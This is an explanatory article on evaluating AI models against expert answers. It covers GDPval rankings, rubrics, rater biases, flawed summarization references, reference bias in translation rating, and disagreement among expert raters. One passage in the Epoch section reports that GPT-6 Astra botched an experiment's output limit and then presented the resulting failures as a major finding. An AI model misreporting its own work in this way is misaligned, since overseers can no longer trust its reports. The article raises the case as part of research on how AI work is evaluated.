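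It is also unclear who graded the latest models. People probably did the grading up to GPT-5.2, since the poster describes grading by experts and gives about 74% for the best model, which matches OpenAI's figure for one version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI lists the occupations and kinds of work behind GPT-5.4's 83.0% but doesn't mention the graders. It gave no *GDPval* score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). It would help to have the details that McCaslin and colleagues want in reports on tests of dangerous capabilities. They want these reports to describe any human graders, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model did the grading, they want the reports to include which model it was and whether anyone compared it with people.

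Models now grade the answers for the main public ranking based on these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same 220 tasks but compares models with one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge at first, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Three models replaced it in June 2026, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2*, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a panel of judges for the current version. OpenAI had also built a model grader for *GDPval*, but recommended human experts.

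The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, so it should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The next two models were within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error of about 26. These ratings can separate models that nearly always match a professional, which a win rate against professionals can't do once it gets close to 100%. But they depend on what the judging models prefer, and a lead over another model isn't evidence that a professional would choose the same work.

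### Working through a rubric

A rubric measures how many of an expert's points an answer covers. Patel and colleagues built theirs from business school cases, which describe a company's problem and come with a solution for the instructor. An automated process turned each solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria, for a total of 615 questions. A model graded the answers, and three trained annotators checked a subset. The annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded the answers before seeing the automated versions, so their check covered the choice of criteria as well as the grading.

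The researchers scored each answer in two ways, by the share of criteria it met and by whether it met all of them:

| Model | Share of criteria met (%) | Answers meeting every criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6 | 32.0 |

Both columns describe the same answers, but the models look close to mastering this kind of work in the first and seem to fail at least half the time in the second. The gap depends heavily on the length of the checklist. If a model met each criterion 88.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them on 54% of five-item lists but only 29% of ten-item lists. So all-or-nothing scores from different tests aren't comparable unless their lists are similar. GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, has 1,275 expert-written criteria for 100 PDFs and gives credit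 only when a model meets every criterion for a task. The best score in September 2026 was 33.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which doesn't mean that two-thirds of what the model wrote was wrong.

Writing a rubric takes work beyond writing the expert's answer, and each rating takes longer. *K-QA* has 201 answers with about eight statements each, so rating each model requires about 1,600 separate checks. But a rubric lets researchers see which points a model missed. Patel and colleagues had less to write because the instructors' solutions already existed.

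The main weakness is that raters only look for what is on the list, so an answer can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. Artificial Analysis deals with this in its version of a legal test from the company Harvey by checking each piece of work against its source documents. Work that contains a serious invention gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Another problem is that if all criteria have equal weight, a minor point counts as much as a vital one. *K-QA* and HealthBench avoid this by weighting their criteria, but someone still has to decide what matters most.

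Qualities such as elegance or a well-organised argument are also hard to assess with a checklist. AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, combines a rubric with pairwise comparison to assess task success, analysis quality and presentation quality.

### Details that change the result

Two studies that use the same method can get different results if they show raters the answers or tasks in a different order. Suppose raters choose the answer on the left 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. A model whose answers always appear on the left would win 55% of comparisons against an equally good expert. Randomly swapping the sides would bring this back to 50%. The order of the tasks matters too, because raters get tired and their standards can drift. Patwardhan and colleagues let graders decide how many tasks to do in a session and didn't randomise the items.

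Length is harder to deal with, since raters tend to prefer the longer answer, as the study by Xu and colleagues showed. Researchers can set a word limit for both the model and the expert, but that changes the task. They can also estimate the effect of length afterwards with a formula such as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bd*,

where *p* is the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer and *d* is how many words longer it is than the expert's. Setting *d* to zero gives the estimated win rate for answers of equal length. If a model's answers were all 200 words longer than the expert's and won 65% of the time, and *b* were 0.003, the adjusted win rate would be about 50%. The adjustment can go too far, however. A more complete answer often needs more words, so correcting for length may also remove credit for useful content. This would be a particular problem for a system like OpenScholar,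 whose advantage was largely its coverage.

Written justifications take time, but they help explain a preference. Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' comments into types of failure. Factual errors appeared in only 2% to 3% of each model's work, while failures to follow instructions, such as leaving out a file, were much more common. The comments reveal only mistakes that graders noticed and thought worth mentioning, so the true rate of factual errors could be higher. The sorting also affects the conclusions. In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions, but in the 2026 version, the figures for those problems add up to 10.0% for GPT-5 and 8.5% for Claude.

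Researchers must also decide how many raters should judge each answer and how to pool their verdicts. If each of three raters independently prefers the model's answer 60% of the time, the majority prefers it 65% of the time. A study that reports majority verdicts will therefore show a bigger lead than one that counts every verdict, even with the same raters.

Extra raters also add less information than their number suggests. An unusually easy task pushes all its verdicts in the same direction, so the 1,980 comparisons for each model in *GDPval* aren't 1,980 independent pieces of evidence. With *n* tasks, *m* verdicts per task and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on the same task, they are worth about

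*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. For 220 tasks with nine verdicts each and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 580, which gives a margin of error of about four points around Claude's 47.6%. Collecting ten times as many verdicts on the same tasks would only reduce it to 3.7 points. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to about 2.9, but professionals would need almost 1,500 hours to produce the extra work before any grading could begin.

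## How good is the expert answer, and how does it sway the rater?

Professionals spent almost seven hours on each *GDPval* task. For the two most popular tests of news summarization, researchers instead took their references from websites. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with the bullet-point highlights published alongside them. XSUM pairs BBC articles with the bold text at the top of the page, which it removes from the article. Nobody wrote the highlights or the bold text as a standard for judging other summaries, but a model's score depended on how closely its summaries matched them.

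### Rating the references themselves

In their 2023 study of news summaries, Zhang, Durmus and colleagues had people rate these references as if they were another model's output. They tested ten language models on 100 articles from each collection. Three crowdworkers marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did best overall. The last row of the table gives the ratings for summaries that the researchers later commissioned from freelance writers.

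| Summaries | Faithful (share) | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Instruct Davinci on CNN/DM | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSUM references | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci on XSUM | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Freelance writers, both collections | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |

Crowdworkers found barely a third of the XSUM references faithful. Of the 17 combinations of model and set-up that the researchers tested on XSUM, only the smallest GPT-3 did worse. The references probably scored low partly because the bold text contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so removing it leaves them unsupported. The problem with the CNN/DM references is that bullet points that make sense next to an article don't necessarily make a readable paragraph. One reference, for an article about a £140,000 handbag, starts with "Rare tote is so exclusive"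 and doesn't mention the maker, Hermes, until its last sentence.

Models that learned from these references wrote less faithful summaries. When the researchers showed Instruct Davinci five XSUM articles with their references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Pegasus and BRIO, two older systems that other researchers had trained on such references, scored only 0.57 and 0.58. Training in following instructions mattered more than model size. On CNN/DM, the smallest model with this training scored 4.02 for coherence, while a GPT-3 model about 500 times larger but without the training scored 2.65.

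In *Evaluation Metrics in the Era of GPT-4*, Sottana, Liang and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with raters who had degrees in English. Three of them scored summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles, comparing three models' outputs and the reference for each article. All three raters gave the references the lowest average score on every criterion. ChatGPT had the best average ranking on every criterion, though it had the lowest ROUGE score of the three models. In text simplification, the references came last or joint last on every criterion. They did better in grammar correction, where they ranked second of four for avoiding needless corrections and third on the other two criteria.

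The raters' average alpha of 0.88 measures agreement on the order of four averages, each based on 100 texts. Raters can agree on that order and still disagree about many of the texts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.07 for overall preference in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The two studies also overlap, because both used the weak references in CNN/DM. They are good evidence that models had overtaken the references in these collections by 2023, but they don't show that models had overtaken experts.

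### What bad references do to a metric

A metric that compares answers with references should work better when the references are good. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they put every pair of models in the same order, and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. With no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. These are the results for ROUGE-L, next to the crowdworkers' ratings of the references:

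| Quality | Rating of the references | Tau between ROUGE-L and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, XSUM | 4.13 out of 5 | 0.71 |
| Relevance, CNN/DM | 3.94 out of 5 | 0.72 |
| Coherence, CNN/DM | 3.20 out of 5 | 0.48 |
| Relevance, XSUM | 3.00 out of 5 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness, CNN/DM | 0.84 out of 1 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness, XSUM | 0.37 out of 1 | −0.27 |

ROUGE-L ordered about 86% of pairs the same way as the raters for relevance on CNN/DM, but only about 37% for faithfulness on XSUM, which is worse than chance. On both rating scales, the metric did better on the qualities that the references had. BERTScore followed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.70 for relevance on CNN/DM and −0.23 for faithfulness on XSUM, so the problem isn't limited to metrics that count shared words.

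The figure is probably negative because systems trained on XSUM learn to write like the references, including their invented facts. Their summaries then share more words with the references than faithful summaries do, and so get higher ROUGE-L scores.

The researchers then recalculated ROUGE-L for XSUM, using the freelance writers' summaries as references. Its correlation with faithfulness became much more positive, although the models' summaries and the formula hadn't changed. Some of the failures that people blame on metrics are therefore caused by poor references. Better references can stop ROUGE-L from ranking less faithful models higher, although it would still have rated "raises blood pressure" above a correct paraphrase.

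### Commissioned references

The term "expert reference" covers answers that took very different amounts of time and money to produce. Zhang and colleagues hired six writers through the freelance site Upwork who had experience with blog posts, product descriptions and similar work, and picked them after a trial in which each candidate summarized five articles. They paid the writers $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes to write. The doctors' answers in *K-QA* each took about two hours and cost about $129.

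The writers' summaries were much better than the old references. They also copied much less from the articles than Instruct Davinci's summaries did, with a density of 2.07 compared with 12.1. In ten pairs the researchers analysed by hand, the writers never copied a whole sentence.

In the blind comparison, five new raters and one of the writers each judged the same 100 pairs and could call a tie. Instruct Davinci tended to exceed word limits, so the researchers asked it for 25 words. Its answers averaged 52 words, compared with 53 for the writers' answers, which removed most of the advantage that a longer answer might have had.

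The researchers expected the writers to fit more facts into the same space, because the writers paraphrased more. But raters found the writers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time. Six raters each judged 100 pairs, giving 600 verdicts. If the alpha of 0.32 is a fair estimate of the correlation between verdicts on the same pair, those 600 verdicts carry about as much information as 230 independent ones. The margin of error is then about six points, so the writers could have had a modest lead or a modest deficit.

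Overall preference was also about even, but an alpha of 0.07 means that the raters hardly agreed on which summary in a pair was better. Individual raters had fairly stable preferences, some for the model and some for the writers. If three raters choose the model 70% of the time and three choose the writers 70% of the time, the total is an even split, although none of the six is indifferent. An even pooled result can therefore mean that two answers are equally good or that they suit different readers.

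The writer who also served as a rater paraphrased heavily when writing, yet preferred Instruct Davinci's copied passages 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to read a different style from the one they write in. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one person's verdicts on 100 pairs, and 57% is within the margin of error of an even split.

Malaviya and colleagues found a cheaper way to get long references for *DOLOMITES*. They recruited 266 people with formal education and at least three years' experience in their fields, and asked each to describe two writing tasks from their job. A language model then drafted examples of the tasks from web documents, and the person who had described the task corrected the drafts and added detail.

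Revising a model's draft is quicker than writing from scratch, but the expert probably keeps some of the model's choices. An expert editing a treatment plan will notice a wrong dose more easily than a missing alternative, because the dose is on the page. Raters using the finished reference may then favour models that organise their answers as the drafting model did. Researchers who use this method could have a few experts answer the same questions without seeing a draft, then check whether models still rank in the same order.

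### Does the reference change the rating?

Even a correct reference could distort ratings through anchoring, the tendency to judge something by comparison with what one saw first. A rater who has just read the reference may mark down a good answer because it differs. Researchers in machine translation, where people have long judged output against a human translation, call this reference bias.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested for it by giving different raters different references. They started with 100 machine translations of Chinese sentences, for each of which they had four translations by professionals. Twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, rated all 100 on how much of the human translation's meaning they expressed, from 1 for none to 5 for all. Each group saw a different set of human translations.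 These are the results for one sentence, which the machine translated as "But all this is beyond the control of you":

| Human translation shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| "But all this is beyond your control." | 3.4 |
| "But you can't choose that." | 2.8 |
| "However, you cannot choose yourself." | 2.0 |
| "However, not everything is up to you to decide." | 2.0 |

Across all 100 sentences, the group averages were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Raters also agreed slightly more with others who had seen the same reference (kappa 0.197) than with those who had seen a different one (0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

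The sentence in the table shows how hard it is to separate bias from a fair reading. "Not everything is up to you" means something different from "all this is beyond your control", so a rater who gives a low mark is answering the question correctly. The mistake is using the reference translation as a stand-in for the Chinese. The researchers also chose sentences where an automatic metric's score depended heavily on the reference, so the effect should be smaller for typical sentences.

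Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found several errors in Fomicheva and Specia's statistics. The confidence intervals were too narrow, partly because Fomicheva and Specia had used an incorrect form of resampling. The corrected intervals for the two kappas overlap. Ma and colleagues also found that raters who saw the same reference could differ in their average ratings by as much as 0.97 points, more than the 0.76-point difference between the highest and lowest groups. They thought the groups might differ only because individual raters do.

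The point about kappa is convincing, but the one about averages is weaker, because averages of five people should vary less than individuals do. The gap between the strictest and most lenient rater in a group was about 0.77 points on average. For five people drawn from a normal distribution, the expected gap is 2.33 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.33 points. The average of five raters would then have a standard deviation of 0.33/√5, or about 0.15. For four such averages, the expected gap between highest and lowest is 2.06 × 0.15, or about 0.3 points. The actual gap between the group averages was more than twice that. This rough calculation assumes strict raters didn't end up in the same group for some other reason, but it suggests the choice of reference affected the ratings.

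Ma and colleagues also ran their own, better experiment, in which professional translators corrected the machine translations while looking only at the original text. A corrected version differs from the machine's only where the machine went wrong, so comparing the two shouldn't penalise a harmless difference in wording. Crowdworkers then scored each machine translation from 0 to 100, once against the corrected version and once against an ordinary reference. The researchers averaged at least 15 scores for each.

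Hardly any translations scored well against the corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference, as some should if raters punish harmless differences. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for 100 translations from Chinese and 0.854 for 70 from English into Spanish. BLEU scores, which do drop for harmless differences, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions. Each language pair had one clear exception. In the Chinese one, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish one, the machine had translated "a straightforward man" as a simple man and the human translator as a sincere one, which are both possible translations but differ in meaning.

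The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues standardised their scores and looked at correlations, so they would not have detected a reference that lowered every rating by half a point. A difference between group averages is that kind of shift. Anyone who uses the same references to rank several models can probably ignore the shift, since it affects them all, but it matters for claims about a single score, such as that a model's answers average 4 out of 5.

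The expert answer probably sways ratings of open-ended answers more than ratings of translations, because a translator has to convey what the source text says, while two good doctors may give the same patient different advice. In the worked example about blood pressure, a rater who has only the doctor's answer can't tell whether the model's extra advice about a blood test is sensible or invented. Raters without medical knowledge may mark the model's answer down to be safe.

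Researchers can test whether their raters' scores depend on which expert wrote the reference answers. They have two experts answer the same questions separately, then randomly assign each rater one expert's answers as the reference. If the two groups' average scores for the same model differ by more than chance would explain, the difference estimates how much the choice of expert affects the score.

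### Would several references help?

Raters who see several references can accept an answer that matches any of them. Professional translators who follow the same guidelines still vary enough for this to be useful. Fomicheva and Specia compared their four human translations with one another and found an average score of only 0.33 on Meteor, a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and allows for synonyms.

If each reference independently covers half of the good answers to a question, two references cover 75% and three cover 87.5%. In practice, the gain from adding references will be smaller, because experts with the same training tend to include and omit the same things.

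More references also mean more mistakes. If 5% of references contain a serious error, about 14% of questions with three references will have at least one that does. A rater who accepts anything that matches a reference will then pass more wrong answers than with a single reference. References can also contradict each other, and someone has to decide whether both are acceptable. At the prices in *K-QA*, three doctors' answers for each of the 201 questions would cost about $78,000. It may be better to pay a second expert to note which parts of the first answer are essential and which alternatives are acceptable.

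Raters can also do without a reference, at least at first. Fomicheva and Specia had five people who knew Chinese rate the translations against the original sentences. Their kappa was 0.190, only slightly below the 0.197 for raters who shared a reference, so in that experiment a reference did little to make ratings more consistent. It did allow people who couldn't read Chinese to take part. For open-ended questions, a rater who knows the subject could record a verdict on the model's answer, then read the reference and record a second one. The first verdict is free of anchoring, and the second can take account of anything the rater missed. Any cases where the two verdicts differ are worth discussing.

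### Is expert work still a useful yardstick?

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that treating a human summary as the correct one was too restrictive when models wrote about as well. They thought single-article news summarization might be near its limit as a test, and recommended judging summaries by how well they served a particular use, which would make ratings depend less on each rater's taste.

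Models still fall short of professionals on harder work. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on *GDPval*. It did so on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This test uses whole projects from freelance sites, including architecture, animation and video, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid freelancer delivered. The best system scored 2.5% when the test first came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

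Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's and give the model credit for a tie, so the method alone doesn't explain a gap of almost 80 points. The type of work must account for much of the gap, and different graders may account for some, especially since it is unclear who graded GPT-5.5 on *GDPval*. Saying that a model has "reached expert level" therefore means little without saying on which task.

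Epoch AI judged models by the standards it sets for its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Every piece of work fell short of that, and a manager would have sent it back or revised it.

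Such grading can catch errors that someone reading only the finished report might well miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Someone who knew how to run the experiment would check the settings first.

Newer models did no better by the pass-or-fail standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

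This is consistent with the *GDPval* results. Graders there choose the better of two pieces of work, which may still need corrections before anyone can use it, while Epoch's graders judge whether the work is ready to use. A model could beat most professionals in the first kind of test and fail every task in the second, as could some professionals. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human employees revise their first drafts, often after comments from colleagues.

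Epoch's choice of tasks also makes it more likely that models will fail all of them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the rest. The removed tasks are then as informative as the scores, so researchers should publish a list of them.

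Expert answers will stop being useful for some purposes sooner than for others. Once models write better summaries than a $4 freelancer, it no longer makes sense to aim for similarity to the freelancer's summary. But a reference can still be right about a fact even if the model writes better prose. For example, the doctor's sentence about taking either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both, is as useful for checking GPT-6.2 Astra as it would have been for checking GPT-3.

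## How far do expert raters agree, and why not further?

When two experts compare long answers without a reference, they typically prefer the same one between half and three-quarters of the time. They disagree partly because of mistakes and unclear questions, and partly because they value different things. More raters and better instructions can reduce mistakes, but they can't resolve differences in values.

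### Gold, silver and bronze

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. They hired five experts at about $31 an hour, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 computer science questions, an expert read and ranked reports from three of six systems, with ties allowed. Reading and ranking took 45 to 50 minutes per question. The experts had no reference answer and followed their own preferences. A second expert ranked the same reports. Each question gave three pairs of reports to compare, for a total of 600 pairs.

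The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, if a tie from one and a winner from the other counts as a disagreement. The paper reports 82.9% agreement when such cases get half credit, but half credit could raise agreement to 77.5% at most. The 82.9% figure makes sense if these cases got full credit. One expert would then have called a tie while the other picked a winner in about 28% of pairs, and the two would have picked opposite winners in only 17%.

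With ties allowed, 55% agreement is also further above chance than it looks. If each expert called ties between 14% and 50% of the time, random verdicts would match on 33% to 39% of pairs, so kappa would be about 0.3.

Agreement also depends on which systems the experts compare. It was 55.3% when they compared the two systems they ranked highest, but 73.1% when they compared the best system with the worst. A study can therefore get higher agreement from the same experts by including some weak answers.

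### Separate criteria and closer expertise

Hwang and colleagues also had experts judge four qualities separately. The experts marked irrelevant passages and scored how well each report covered the points they expected. They then picked five to eight central claims and checked how many had full support (citation recall) and how many citations supported their claims (citation precision). These judgements and the overall ranking took 90 minutes for three reports. A model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same qualities.

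The researchers did this with two sets of questions. For one, four experts each chose five existing questions close to their field, which gave 60 pairs. For the other, all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, which gave 75 pairs. The table shows how often the grader's scores picked the same winner as the expert, in percent:

| Grader's score | Expert's overall preference, nearby questions | Expert's overall preference, own questions | Expert's rating of the same quality, nearby questions | Expert's rating of the same quality, own questions |
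|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 54.7 |
| Coverage | 25.0 | 25.3 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 49.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of all four | 65.0 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 58.7 |

The grader's coverage score matched the experts' overall preference on only a quarter of pairs, but matched their coverage ratings on about 60%. Overall preference is therefore a poor check on a score for a single quality.

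Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader is closer to experts with general knowledge of a topic than to specialists. Overall agreement was higher on nearby questions (65.0%) than on the experts' own (57.3%), but each figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points, so the difference could easily be chance. So could the opposite change for relevance. The researchers also had to replace one of the systems between the two sets of questions.

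In the main experiment, the grader agreed with the experts more closely when ranking systems (Kendall's tau of 0.40) than when ranking individual reports (0.25). Much of the disagreement about systems came from Elicit, which the grader ranked second and the experts ranked fifth, possibly because the researchers had reformatted its reports to match the others. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems was 0.70. For individual reports, it was only 0.36 even on pairs where the experts agreed with each other. A grader like this can help choose a system, but it isn't reliable for judging a single report.

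### Three experts on every pair

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428.

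These comparisons were difficult by design. The researchers removed reports with obvious factual errors or muddled citations and kept only the two best for each question. Agreement might have been higher if they had chosen the reports at random.

Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50% in every field, as it is overall, two experts agreed on only about 75% of pairs even in law, where a report is easier to check, and on about 67% in the arts.

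### Two explanations for the same numbers

Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it 82.7% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on

0.827² + 0.173² = 71.4% of pairs.

Now suppose that the experts never make mistakes but value different things. On 42.8% of pairs they all prefer the same report, and on the other 57.2% half of them prefer each one. Two experts then agree on

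0.428 + 0.572/2 = 71.4% of pairs.

Under both explanations, all three experts would also agree on 57.1% of pairs, close to the actual 57.8%. We therefore can't tell from Lv and colleagues' figures whether the experts made mistakes or had different values.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model that learns from these labels. That is right if the experts disagree because their values differ, since the majority on a divided pair then depends on which three experts judged it. If they disagree because they make mistakes, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority 92% of the time. Adding raters would also help, since a majority of five would be right 96% of the time.

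Having all 16 experts judge the same pairs would help distinguish the explanations. Most votes should be around 13 to 3 if the disagreement comes from mistakes, whereas differences in values should produce many unanimous votes and many close to 8 to 8.

### The case for error

People who treat disagreement as error try to reduce it with training, clearer criteria and more raters. This can work well, since raters agree almost perfectly on some narrow factual criteria.

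The best evidence on open-ended answers comes from Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors on whether a model's reply met a given criterion. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two raters. For some of the questions, doctors had also separately recorded whether anything was uncertain and why:

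| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Doctors disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0 |

Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference. If fixing those questions reduced their disagreement rate to 13.2%, the rate across all three groups would fall by almost a third, from about 19% to 13%. This estimate assumes that the unclear questions caused the disagreement.

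Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. The type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Differences in how strict the doctors were overall account for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. This doesn't rule out differences in values, because a doctor who is strict about warnings and lenient about missing details could look average overall. In HealthBench, raters also judge one criterion at a time, so they don't have to decide how much each quality matters.

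Clearer criteria can also increase agreement without making verdicts more valid. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with model graders by rewriting the parts of the instructions that the graders disagreed on. On a set of summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. Human raters might respond differently.

### The case for a difference in values

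Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often treat disagreement among raters as noise. Plank uses "human label variation" for cases where more than one judgement is plausible, and "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. A majority vote or an average hides the difference between the two. Plank therefore wants researchers to publish every rater's verdict, but says that how to separate errors from real variation is still unsolved.

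A single overall score can hide a lot of disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much human raters agreed on them. For every criterion, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, show how people can see the same qualities in two answers and still prefer different ones. They asked seven people to compare two explanations of inflation, one that likened it to blowing up a balloon and one that gave a textbook definition. All seven said the balloon answer used analogy more, and six said the definition was more informative. But three preferred the balloon answer overall and four preferred the definition.

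Across 23 such cases, pairs of raters agreed 92.3% of the time about individual qualities but only 62.1% of the time about which answer was better. The gap is probably smaller for typical answers, since the researchers picked 21 of the cases because model graders disagreed about the winner. Many of the questions about individual qualities were also easy, such as which answer was more concise.

Splitting a judgement into parts helps less when the parts are also matters of opinion. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four motivated computer science students and gave them clear guidelines, unlimited time and the chance to ask questions. The students judged models' answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style. Across four pairs of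 models and these five qualities, Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged 0.06, about as low as the alpha of 0.07 for overall preference in the study of news summaries.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain such low agreement. But the students weren't experts in education, and even careful people can be inconsistent when two answers are close. Zhao and colleagues call such votes arbitrary but argue that they are still informative, because they can show that two models are about equally good.

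Hwang and colleagues found signs that experts also give different weight to the same qualities. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and whether the citations supported the claims. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes a good answer. However, each expert rated separate qualities for at most 30 pairs, so some of the differences in weights could be due to chance.

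*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about business proposals. Nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, had scored proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers asked the experts to describe their criteria, then tried to get a small language model to reproduce each expert's scores. Before any adaptation, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. This suggests that experts use the scale very differently, although they may also have scored different proposals.

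Lin and colleagues also compared versions of the model with and without the experts' stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered the model's accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for one. The researchers suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. If so, even a more detailed rubric may never capture everything an expert considers.

This result may have other explanations. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have misremembered how they decided. The method may also have been too weak to use the criteria, since the adapted model matched the experts' innovativeness scores only about 4% of the time.

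### Asking the same rater twice

If an expert disagrees with a colleague because they value different things, the expert should usually reach the same verdict again a few weeks later, but a verdict that was a lapse or close to a guess will often change.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Raters matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and other raters' labels 66.7% of the time. On a simple model, the share of disagreement that comes from raters' inconsistency with themselves is their rate of disagreement with themselves (25.8%) divided by their rate of disagreement with others (33.3%), or about 77%. Stable differences between raters would account for the rest.

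This supports the error explanation, but only for tasks like these. The researchers chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, and labelling a short text is very different from judging a long answer. Raters can also look more consistent than they are because they remember their earlier labels, or less consistent because they have really changed their minds.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed classifying items by whether raters agree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. If each rater is consistent but they disagree with one another, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The researchers also struggled to agree on the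 labels, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, so the problem may be the labels rather than the theory.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two answers were. Agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was low, with an alpha of 0.33, but when raters saw a pair again after a long delay, they gave the same score in 19 of 24 cases. Raters seem to have applied stable personal standards, although there were only 24 repeats and alpha can't be directly compared with a percentage of exact matches.

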